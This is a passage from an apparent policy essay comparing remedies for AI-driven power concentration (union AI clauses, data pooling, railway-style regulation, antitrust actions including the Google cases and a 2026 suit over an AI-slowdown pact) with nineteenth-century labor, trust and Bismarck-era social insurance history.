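Studios can still generate scripts under the contract, but it removes much of the saving. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft cannot use it to reduce the writer's credit or to pay the writer as if someone else had already written the story. In terms of the ceiling, the union reduced what studios would gain from the substitute. Hollywood actors won a related rule that year. Studios may not digitally reproduce an actor's likeness without consent and payment, as former union organizer Marty Manley notes in an essay for American Compass.

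The writers had unusual advantages. AI wrote poor scripts in 2023, and one negotiation covered all the major studios, so no studio had to fear that a rival would get a cheaper deal. Few other workers are in this position. Bharat Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, cites Brookings Institution research finding that the sectors most exposed to AI have unusually low union membership. Manley puts it below 2 percent in finance, insurance and software.

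Since then, AI clauses have reached much smaller workplaces:

- **Universities.** A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University bars layoffs from union jobs "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to a toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026).
- **Shops.** Seven workers at a Washington bookshop approved a contract under which AI may assist their work but not replace it, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.
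- **Health care.** Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, agreed with an alliance of unions to include workers in its decisions about AI, as MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes.
- **News.** Journalists at Reuters authorized a strike in November 2026 after a year of talks. In December they reached a tentative deal with a 12 percent raise and limits on AI, according to Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*.

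Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) finds that two large unions have brought AI clauses into contract talks, and cites an arbitration ruling as evidence of employers' resistance.

A clause that bans layoffs resulting directly from AI does not cover layoffs that the employer blames on the budget, and it does not help people whom the employer never hires. A university that loses 5 percent of its staff to retirement and resignation each year could shrink by almost a quarter in five years by not replacing them, even though the clause protected current members. The AFT's model contract also includes a right to audit AI systems, which would help a union find out whether AI was the real reason for a cut.

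### Organizing inside AI companies

AI companies' employees have more direct leverage over them than other workers do. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. No union took part, but the threat worked much as a strike would.

The staff used this leverage to restore their boss, and many of them shared in the company's rising value. Employees have also opposed management. In 2018 several thousand Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2025 some staff at Google DeepMind in London sought union representation, partly because they were concerned about military uses of their work.

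Formal unions remain rare in the wider industry. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* dates the first certified bargaining union at a major American technology company to 2022, at the video game maker Activision Blizzard. AI researchers have less need for a union than most workers, since they can move to a rival for more money. They often also own shares, so a strike that hurts the company would hurt them. American law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which models they release or who may buy them.

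AI researchers' leverage may not last. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, so researchers may be in the position of handloom weavers in their golden age, before the power loom. If they want commitments from their employers on safety or on the use of their work, they will probably get better terms now than after AI can do most of the research. Contractors who label data and grade model output need a union more than researchers do, but companies can replace them far more easily.

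### Bargaining over data

AI companies also depend on people they do not employ, whose articles, pictures, research and conversations they use to train models. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that these people bargain as a group. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero, and most of the gain goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Vincent and colleagues fear that this could concentrate wealth in a few hands and leave everyone else with little reason to produce new information.

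Under the proposal, writers, scientists or patients would pool their data in an organization they trust. It would negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting, and could withhold the data if talks failed. The members would have to block other ways of getting the same data, such as automated copying from websites. Software would need to track where data came from and estimate how much it improved a model, so both sides could judge an offer.

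Vincent and colleagues consider the law perhaps the most basic obstacle. A union of employees can bargain over wages, but independent producers who jointly set a price may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to declare such groups legal. They consider regulation of AI companies too slow and too exposed to lobbying to be enough on its own. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power, because using them profitably still takes capital.

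The same ceiling applies to data as to labor. If a company can build a model worth 100 with a news archive and one worth 97 without it, it will pay at most 3 for the archive. Publishers who stay outside the pool lower the price further, and data is hard to remove from models already trained. Pooling is most promising for information that is unpublished or does not yet exist, such as new medical records, expert demonstrations and tomorrow's news. In the United States, it also depends on how far courts let companies train on copyrighted work without permission.

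Payment for data would mainly provide income, and might even help the largest developers, since OpenAI could easily afford a license fee that could stop a start-up. Terms on how a company may use the data would come closer to limiting its power. For example, a medical data pool could refuse to let an insurer set premiums using a model trained on the pool's records.

### Will AI revive unions or weaken them?

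The New Republic argues that AI will make organizing harder because it eliminates jobs before the people in them start to see themselves as workers with common interests. Office workers tend to see themselves this way only after they lose their jobs. A second reason for pessimism is that unions have the most to offer when their members are hard to replace, and AI could make them easier to replace.

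Unions are also starting from a low rate of organizing. By Manley's figures, American private-sector unions organize between 40,000 and 90,000 workers a year in a private workforce of 135 million. Raising membership by one percentage point would take 1.35 million new members, or 15 years at the higher rate, even if unions lost no existing members. White reports that the NLRB averaged more than 7,500 union elections a year in the 1970s and has not held more than 2,000 in any year since 2009.

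Unions have rarely grown steadily. Farber and colleagues find that almost all of the American growth came in two short bursts, after the Wagner Act and during the Second World War. British membership doubled in four years around the dock strike. This history offers some hope, because AI could set off another burst by threatening millions of people in similar jobs at once, including professionals who never saw a reason to join. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need a counterweight as employers introduce AI. But the federal government actively supported unions during both American bursts, and a common threat without legal support might produce petitions but little union growth.

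Several proposals would therefore change the law. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* favors bargaining across whole industries, which would make it harder for rivals to undercut a company that has signed a union contract. Ramamurti suggests councils for exposed occupations such as programming and finance, modeled on California's Fast Food Council, where representatives of workers and employers can set binding standards. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* would require employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it, and would put workers on company boards.

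Manley doubts that traditional unions can help much with AI and prefers works councils, which are elected committees that advise on workplace changes. The Wagner Act is an obstacle because it forbids employers to fund workers' organizations, a rule meant to prevent fake unions. Manley also cites studies of worker representatives on European company boards. These studies found more investment but no effect on pay or layoffs, so board seats apparently do not replace the power to strike.

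Sector-wide bargaining looks like the strongest of these ideas, provided that workers keep the right to strike. It has been used in the Nordic countries, where, Ramamurti reports, unions have accepted new technology in return for retraining or wage protection. In the United States, it would need legislation that unions have not been strong enough to win.

Any of these measures would reach the employer more easily than the AI developer. In 1820 the mill owner employed the workers and owned the looms, so a strike hurt the person who controlled the machines. If paralegals strike in 2026, their law firm loses business, but the company whose model reads the documents loses at most one customer and may sell more to the firm's rivals. Limits on AI across many industries would reduce developers' sales, but unions that represent 6 percent of private-sector workers cannot impose them. Even with such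 limits, developers would own the compute and decide who may use their models and at what price.

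## Antitrust and railway regulation

Iowa wheat farmers in 1870 could not sell their crops without railways and grain warehouses. Because they did not work for these companies, they could not gain leverage over them by striking, as employees could. Businesses that depend on another company's AI models or compute are in a similar position today.

Americans tried two responses to private monopoly, supervision and breakup. Under supervision, a company kept its monopoly, but a public body limited its prices and made it serve everyone on similar terms. With breakup, the government divided a dominant company in the hope that its parts would compete. Supervision came first, because splitting the line in half would not have brought competition to a small town with one railway.

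### Grain warehouses and railway rates

Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws that capped railway or warehouse charges or set up commissions to control them. People called these the Granger laws, after the Grange, a farmers' society with several hundred thousand members. Merchants also pressed for the laws, especially in towns that paid higher freight rates than their rivals.

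In 1874, nine firms controlled all fourteen of Chicago's large grain warehouses and agreed on their prices each year. Illinois capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. One firm, Munn and Scott, objected that the cap took its property without due process of law. The Supreme Court upheld the cap seven to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the whole community, and that owners who disliked the cap should appeal to the voters.

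In 1886, the Supreme Court ruled in an Illinois case that only Congress, not the states, could regulate interstate railway rates. The railway in that case had charged 15 cents per 100 pounds from Peoria to New York but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Railways commonly cut rates where they faced competition and made up the lost revenue where they did not.

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. The act required railways to publish their rates and keep them "reasonable and just". They could no longer give secret rebates to favored customers, or charge more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. The act also banned pooling, in which railways shared traffic or revenue instead of competing for it. A new five-member body, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), heard complaints.

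For almost twenty years the ICC was weak. It needed a court to enforce its orders, and judges often reheard the evidence from the beginning. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC had no power to set rates. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, had already advised a railway president in 1892 not to seek the ICC's abolition, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

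The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that railways wanted federal regulation from the start, to protect them from price wars. This helps explain why railways supported a 1903 law that strengthened the ban on rebates, which large customers had been extracting from them. It explains the original act less well, because Congress banned pooling, which was the railways' own remedy for price wars.

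The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set maximum rates after a complaint and made its orders take effect unless a court stopped them. The act also barred railways from carrying goods they produced, apart from timber. Some railways owned coal mines and so had an incentive to overcharge rival mines for transport. The Supreme Court weakened the ban in 1909 by letting a railway own shares in a separate mining company.

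A regulator with real power could also do harm. After 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission repeatedly refused rate increases, and the historian Albro Martin argued that this deprived the railways of investment. Others dispute how much of the railways' later decline the refusals explain. The problem is hard to avoid in any industry that needs a lot of new capital, since a price low enough to please customers may be too low to pay for expansion.

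### Small refiners against Standard Oil

Railway rates also helped create the best-known trust. In 1872, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and a few other refiners made a secret plan with the railways, which would charge 80 cents to carry a barrel of crude oil to Cleveland. Members of the scheme would get back 40 cents on each barrel they shipped, plus 40 cents on each barrel their rivals shipped, so if a member and a rival each shipped one barrel, the member would pay nothing overall.

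Oil producers in Pennsylvania refused to sell to the members, and the scheme collapsed before the rates took effect. But in the same few weeks Rockefeller bought most of the competing refineries in Cleveland, whose owners had reason to think they could not survive. By 1880 Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil.

Standard Oil's customers did not obviously suffer. Lamp kerosene fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in the mid-1880s, thanks to plentiful crude oil and efficient refining. Most of the anger came from producers, small refiners and shippers, who had lost control of their businesses. Journalists brought their complaint to a national audience. Henry Demarest Lloyd attacked the company in *The Atlantic* in 1881, and Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oilman, published her history of it in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902.

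Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 with one vote against it in the Senate and none in the House. Section 1 banned every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrained trade between states. Section 2 made it a crime to monopolize such trade. Offenders risked fines and prison, and anyone they injured could sue for three times the damage. The act did not define its main terms, so judges had to decide what they meant.

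### Why judges used the act against unions

The American Sugar Refining Company bought four Philadelphia competitors in 1892, which gave it about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. The government sued to undo the purchases, but the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. E. C. Knight* in January 1895. It held that refining was manufacturing, not commerce, so Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to stop a company from monopolizing refining.

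Four months later the same court upheld the jailing of Eugene Debs over the Pullman strike. A lower court had relied on the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the government's general power to keep trains and mail moving. Olney, by then attorney general, oversaw both cases. He pursued the strikers energetically, but he had little faith in using the Sherman Act against companies, and his department presented a weak case against the sugar trust.

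Olney's preferences are only part of the explanation. A union is literally a combination, and Congress had discussed exempting unions and farmers' groups but left the exemption out of the final text. Judges had also long treated unions as conspiracies. A strike visibly stops goods from moving, whereas after a merger they still move, perhaps at a higher price.

The Danbury Hatters' case showed how costly the Sherman Act could be to workers. Starting in 1902, the hatmakers' union urged shops across the country to boycott Dietrich Loewe, a Connecticut manufacturer who would not recognize the union. Loewe sued individual members. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott violated the act, and by 1915 the members owed about $252,000 in tripled damages and costs. Some nearly lost their homes before other unions helped pay.

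The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and limited injunctions in labor disputes. Union leaders celebrated, but in 1921 the Supreme Court read the new protection so narrowly that secondary boycotts remained illegal. Unions did not get dependable relief until the 1930s.

### The merger wave of 1895 to 1904

In the late 1890s the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act firmly to cartels, in which separate companies agree on prices or divide customers. It struck down agreements among railways in two decisions, and in 1899 it ruled against six makers of iron pipe that had rigged bids for city contracts. By then the six had merged with several rivals into a single company, whose management could set prices and assign customers in ways the separate companies could not legally agree to.

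Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2018), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, note that many businesspeople read the *Knight* decision as permission to merge. The largest merger wave in American history followed. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into combinations between 1895 and 1904. Of the 93 combinations whose market shares she could trace, 42 controlled at least 70 percent of their industry. U.S. Steel, which the banker J. P. Morgan put together in 1901, made about two-thirds of the country's steel.

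The Sherman Act was not the only cause of the mergers. Lamoreaux stresses price wars in industries with expensive new plants, which kept producing at a loss during the depression of the 1890s because standing idle cost even more. Britain had a merger wave around 1900 without any ban on cartels. In Germany, where courts enforced cartel agreements, companies had less reason to merge, and many formed cartels instead. American companies would probably have tried to escape competition under any law, and the Sherman Act probably pushed them toward mergers, which were more permanent than cartels.

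### What investors expected from Theodore Roosevelt

The government could have tested the limits of *Knight*, but President William McKinley's administration never did. McKinley's attorneys general said the decision prevented them from acting. Baker and colleagues find this unconvincing, since later rulings had made other legal approaches available. McKinley had also won the 1896 election with at least $3.5 million, raised largely from wealthy industrialists and financiers, compared with a little over $400,000 for the Democrats. Standard Oil and J. P. Morgan were among the donors.

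An anarchist shot President McKinley on September 6, 1901. His vice president, Theodore Roosevelt, had criticized the trusts as governor of New York. Congress, the courts and the attorney general stayed the same, so Baker and colleagues could estimate how much investors thought the president's own attitude to antitrust enforcement affected the value of companies. They tracked share prices on the New York Stock Exchange through four pieces of news.

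| September 1901 | News | Average change in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | McKinley shot the previous afternoon | −6.2% |
| 9th | Doctors expect McKinley to recover | +3.3% |
| 13th | McKinley close to death | −5.1% |
| 16th | Roosevelt promises to continue McKinley's policies | +4.9% |

The fall on the 13th is the most informative. If investors had feared only unrest, prices should already have reflected that fear on the 7th. Baker and colleagues compared 48 railways and industrial companies. After the shooting, those with recent mergers lost 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than the others, after adjusting for their usual movement with the market. Companies whose merger plans had failed lost 2 to 3 points less, presumably because they would gain if the government restrained their larger rivals.

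The sample is small, and Roosevelt differed from McKinley on other subjects too. Baker and colleagues checked whether tariffs, labor policy or ties to McKinley's donors explained the pattern, and found that none did. Roosevelt soon broke his promise to continue McKinley's policies. McKinley's administration had started three antitrust cases, against targets such as California coal dealers, while Roosevelt's started 43, including suits against Standard Oil and American Tobacco. Profits at the railways most exposed to antitrust fell about 10 percent relative to other railways.

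All this happened under the same statute, which is good evidence that enforcement can matter as much as legislation. Higher or lower profits, however, do not show whether customers were better off.

### Two breakups and what the owners kept

Roosevelt's first major target was Northern Securities, a holding company that Morgan and the railway builder James J. Hill had formed to control three large railways in the northwest. In 1904 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dissolve it. The company handed its railway shares back to its own shareholders in proportion to their stakes, so Hill and Morgan still controlled the railways, which kept cooperating and merged in 1970.

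The government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won in the Supreme Court in May 1911. The Court ordered the company to give up its subsidiaries within six months, which left 34 separate companies. It also announced the "rule of reason", under which the Sherman Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade.

New competitors had weakened Standard Oil before the 1911 ruling that broke it up. Companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew quickly after the Texas oil discoveries of 1901, and Standard's share of refining had dropped to about 64 percent before the ruling. The breakup at first added little competition. Most of the successor companies sold in separate territories and had the same main shareholders, and in 1917 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that they were still not really competing.

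The clearest benefit was in technology. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana refinery, had developed a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude, but headquarters in New York had refused to pay for the equipment. Once Standard Oil of Indiana could decide for itself, it built it and licensed the process to others. Over time the successors did enter each other's markets.

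Rockefeller owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, so after the breakup he owned about a quarter of each piece. Demand for gasoline was rising with car ownership, and investors could now see how profitable the individual companies were. According to the biographer Ron Chernow, Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. The breakup reduced one management's control over the oil industry but made Rockefeller richer, and reducing his fortune would have required a tax.

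In the election of 1912, Roosevelt favored permanent federal supervision of big companies, while Woodrow Wilson, who won, wanted to restore competition. Congress drew on both approaches in two 1914 laws. The Clayton Act banned several practices that could weaken competition, including exclusive deals, sharing directors with competitors, and buying a rival's shares. The FTC Act created a standing agency to police unfair methods of competition. A company could still buy a rival's factories instead of its shares until Congress closed that gap in 1950.

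### Chips and cloud computing

Concentration differs greatly among the layers of the AI industry. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Nvidia has competition from AMD and from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, but nobody has found a quick substitute for TSMC or ASML.

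Cloud companies rent out computing power. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found the same year that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched providers annually. Transfer fees and technical differences make switching expensive. AI developers can also rent from newer, specialized companies such as CoreWeave, so these figures understate their choices, at least when chips are not scarce.

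Large cloud companies own stakes in AI developers that rent computing power from them. Microsoft holds a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined these partnerships, then worth more than $20 billion. They found that the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and that some cloud partners had rights to be consulted, share in revenue or receive confidential information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could deny other developers access to computing power.

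So far regulators have studied these deals more than they have changed them. In 2024 the CMA decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. A minority stake and a long supply contract can therefore create dependence without counting as a merger, much as the combinations of the 1890s escaped a law designed for cartels.

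### Models and applications

Competition among the leading AI models is intense, whereas Standard Oil in 1880 had no rival that could match its product within weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google first in late October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that it performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task.

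Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leaders. They limit what a leading developer can charge. Suppose the best model does a job worth 100 to a customer, and an open model does it well enough to be worth 80 and costs 5 to run. The customer gains 75 from the open model, so the leader can charge at most 25. In general,

highest price = extra value of the better model + cost of running the open one

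If the open model cannot do the job at all, this limit disappears and the leader can charge up to 100. A lag of a few months therefore matters little for routine office work but a great deal for tasks that only the newest models can do.

Two facts weaken the case for optimism. Only about three companies compete at the top, and all of them need compute from the more concentrated layers of the industry. METR also found that AI is accelerating AI research, so a small lead could start to widen by itself. The changes of leader in the autumn are evidence that this has not happened yet, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen in 2028.

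Applications, from legal research to customer service, are the least concentrated layer because a small company can build a product on someone else's model. The danger is that the model's developer will launch a competing product and give it better terms. Control over what people see first on a phone or browser is another source of power, and the one American courts have dealt with.

### Google keeps its businesses

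In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, where it handled about 90 percent of American queries. Google had paid phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. It paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*).

The remedies Judge Mehta ordered against Google in September 2025 also cover AI products. The Department of Justice says Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, and may not stop partners from offering rival AI products. Google must also share some of its search index and user behavior data with competitors, and supply them with search results and ads while they develop their own. But Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban payments for default placement, partly because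 AI already threatened Google's position.

Google's continued payments for default placement may matter more than the end of exclusivity. Suppose Google earns 100 a year from a phone's users when it is the default and 60 when it is not, because many people would choose it anyway. A new rival would earn 25 as the default. Google would pay up to 40 for the position and the rival only 25, so Google would win an open auction every year. The shared data might still improve the rival's product enough for it to earn more per user.

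In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google. She had found that the company illegally forced publishers to use its software for selling ads if they wanted access to its ad exchange. The government and 17 states wanted Google to sell both (Montoya 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*). Brinkema thought a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, and instead ordered Google to change its conduct.

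Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting breakups, and argues that both judges identified the tools Google used against competitors but let it keep them. Investors seem to have been relieved. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 45 percent in the year after Mehta's ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it from a breakup* (2026). Enthusiasm for AI explains some of that rise, so the remedies can't account for all of it.

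MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that Google wants the appeals court to overturn the verdict in the search case, while the government is asking it to reverse Mehta's decision on payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. One of the three was the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency is appealing. A court is therefore unlikely to break up an AI company soon, especially one that grew by building better models. In 1920, the Supreme Court refused the government's request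 to dissolve U.S. Steel, holding that size alone was no offense.

### Compute as a public utility

The railway laws suggest a different approach, in which the owner of scarce infrastructure keeps it but must serve all customers on fair terms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, proposes this approach, with tools that include equal treatment of customers, publicly provided computing, and a separation between cloud companies and businesses that compete with their customers. The separation resembles the 1906 rule that barred railways from carrying their own coal.

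The EU has taken some steps toward easier access. Its Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch providers since September 2025 and bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act does not require providers to rent their best chips to competitors.

An obligation to serve everyone is harder to apply to compute than to rail freight. A railway could usually add another wagon of wheat, but when chips are scarce, giving one developer more means giving another less, so a supervisor would need to decide who comes first. Internal use is an even larger problem. If a company has 100,000 chips, keeps 70,000 for its own models and rents out 30,000, a rule of equal treatment for customers covers only the 30,000. To reach the rest, the law would have to force the company to charge its own AI division the market price or to separate that division from the chip rental business.

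Regulating AI companies' prices raises the same difficulty that the ICC had after 1910. Data centers need enormous investment, and a price cap that looks fair now could discourage companies from building more later. Rules against discrimination between customers carry less of this risk, because a company can still charge a high price as long as it charges everyone the same.

### Is an agreement to slow AI a cartel?

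Antitrust law could also prevent AI companies from restraining themselves. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for the sake of safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

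The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly deprive customers of what competition would have given them, just as a cartel does when it limits production. They accept that any company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But they object to a private agreement, and their lead lawyer says it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to deals among profit-seeking companies.

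The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Similar public statements are usually not enough, but courts do not require a signed contract. In a 1939 case, the manager of a Texas theater chain sent eight film distributors a letter that listed all eight as recipients and demanded new restrictions on other theaters. The distributors adopted them, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy. The plaintiffs suing the AI companies have the public invitation and the public replies as evidence, but their evidence on conduct will be weaker, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new flagship models in the following two months.

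If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, the safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court held that general claims that competition is dangerous should be addressed to Congress. There is also reason to distrust such agreements, since in 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a cooperative program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

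Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one, and within days OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The request found little sympathy in Washington. Huamani quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield. By October the administration was calling the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which described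 the requested exemption as broad. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

Legal protection for safety collaboration is a more modest proposal than an antitrust waiver that lets companies agree to slow down. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust may deter companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when that would clearly help. An article in Lawfare suggests a safe harbor modeled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Even without new legislation, regulators could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

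The Justice Department and FTC are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). This gives regulators a convenient opportunity to clarify how the rules apply to AI safety agreements. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. In November, the Chamber asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow down for safety is ordinary cooperation or needs special protection.

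Guidance from regulators should be enough to let companies share test results and incident warnings, since this does not require them to agree on what they will sell. An agreement on the pace of development is different, because it would give the largest developers joint control over the speed of the whole industry. Congress set a precedent for allowing such agreements only under supervision in 1948, when it let railways set rates jointly if the ICC approved the arrangement. For AI, a government limit that applies to every company would be a cleaner solution, because companies do not form a cartel by obeying a law.

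### What each remedy could reach

| Layer | Breakup | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hard: the narrowest bottlenecks are single companies outside the United States | Could stop a supplier from favoring some customers |
| Cloud | Could separate cloud services from AI development | Strongest case, if it also covers internal use |
| Models | Possible, but rivalry is already strong | Could protect businesses that build on a model |
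| Applications | Little need so far | Could keep defaults and app distribution open |

Cloud computing is the best target for both remedies. A cloud company that also develops models has a motive to favor its own models, and the two businesses could operate separately. Amazon could rent out data centers without training models, just as a railway could carry coal without mining it. The *Northern Securities* case shows why the separation would have to extend to ownership. If Google were split into a cloud company and an AI company and its shareholders received shares in both, the two companies would have the same owners and their managements might keep cooperating.

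Breaking up a model developer would be easier than breaking up a refinery in one way, since each successor could receive a complete copy of the model, but researchers and compute would still have to be divided. Two half-size laboratories might also race each other harder, which would increase competition and possibly danger. As long as rivals and open-weight models are close behind, blocking mergers among the leaders would achieve more with fewer drawbacks. One precedent is Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022 after the FTC sued to stop it.

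Neither antitrust law nor railway-style regulation would do much to help a paralegal whose work an AI model now does. Stronger competition would make the model cheaper, and law firms might then replace paralegals sooner.

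## Social insurance

A paralegal who loses a job to an AI model needs an income, as did a miner who crushed a hand in 1880. The miner could turn to savings, relatives, charity or poor relief, and a few employers and guilds ran sickness funds. Social insurance required workers and employers to pay regularly into funds that supported workers who fell ill, had an accident or grew old. Germany was the first country to introduce it nationally, while its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was also trying to destroy the workers' party.

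### Bismarck's three laws

| Law | Whom it covered | What it paid | Who paid for it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness, 1883 | Industrial workers | Doctors, medicine and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Local funds with elected boards |
| Accident, 1884 | Mostly the same workers | Up to two-thirds of former pay from the 14th week; pensions for widows and children | Employers | Employers' associations, by industry |
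| Old age and disability, 1889 | Nearly all wage earners, including farm workers | A small pension at 70, or earlier for people unable to work | Workers and employers equally, plus a state subsidy | Regional public institutions |

Germany's sickness insurance began in December 1884. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) reports that contributions averaged about 1.5 percent of wages. On a wage of 20 marks a week, the worker contributed 20 pfennigs and the employer 10. A worker who stayed home for more than three days had to see one of the fund's doctors, who decided whether the illness justified sick pay. Inspectors then visited to check that the patient was following the doctor's orders, and patients who broke their curfew could lose their sick pay. Inspectors in Leipzig made about 229,000 visits in 1896.

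Before 1884, an injured worker in Germany usually had to prove that the employer or a manager was at fault. The accident law passed that year compensated workers regardless of fault. Employers alone financed it, but the sickness funds covered the first 13 weeks after an accident, so workers paid much of the cost of minor injuries. Old-age pensions ranged from about 106 to 191 marks a year, too little to live on.

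The laws also moved some of the cost of poor relief from taxpayers to workers and employers. Bismarck had wanted the state to pay part of the accident insurance so that workers would feel they owed their security to the state, but parliament refused.

### A ban on socialism

In 1878, after two attempts to assassinate the emperor, Bismarck blamed the socialists without good evidence and had parliament pass the Anti-Socialist Law. It banned the party's associations, meetings and newspapers. Within a year the authorities had closed more than 200 associations and banned 400 publications. By the time the law lapsed in September 1890, courts had sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison, according to German History in Documents and Images. Socialists could still run for parliament as individuals, so elections remained their main legal way to reach the public.

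Bismarck intended social insurance to succeed where the ban on socialist organizations was failing. In 1881 he said it would "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". The law was a concession, but the socialists wanted broader reform and voted against it.

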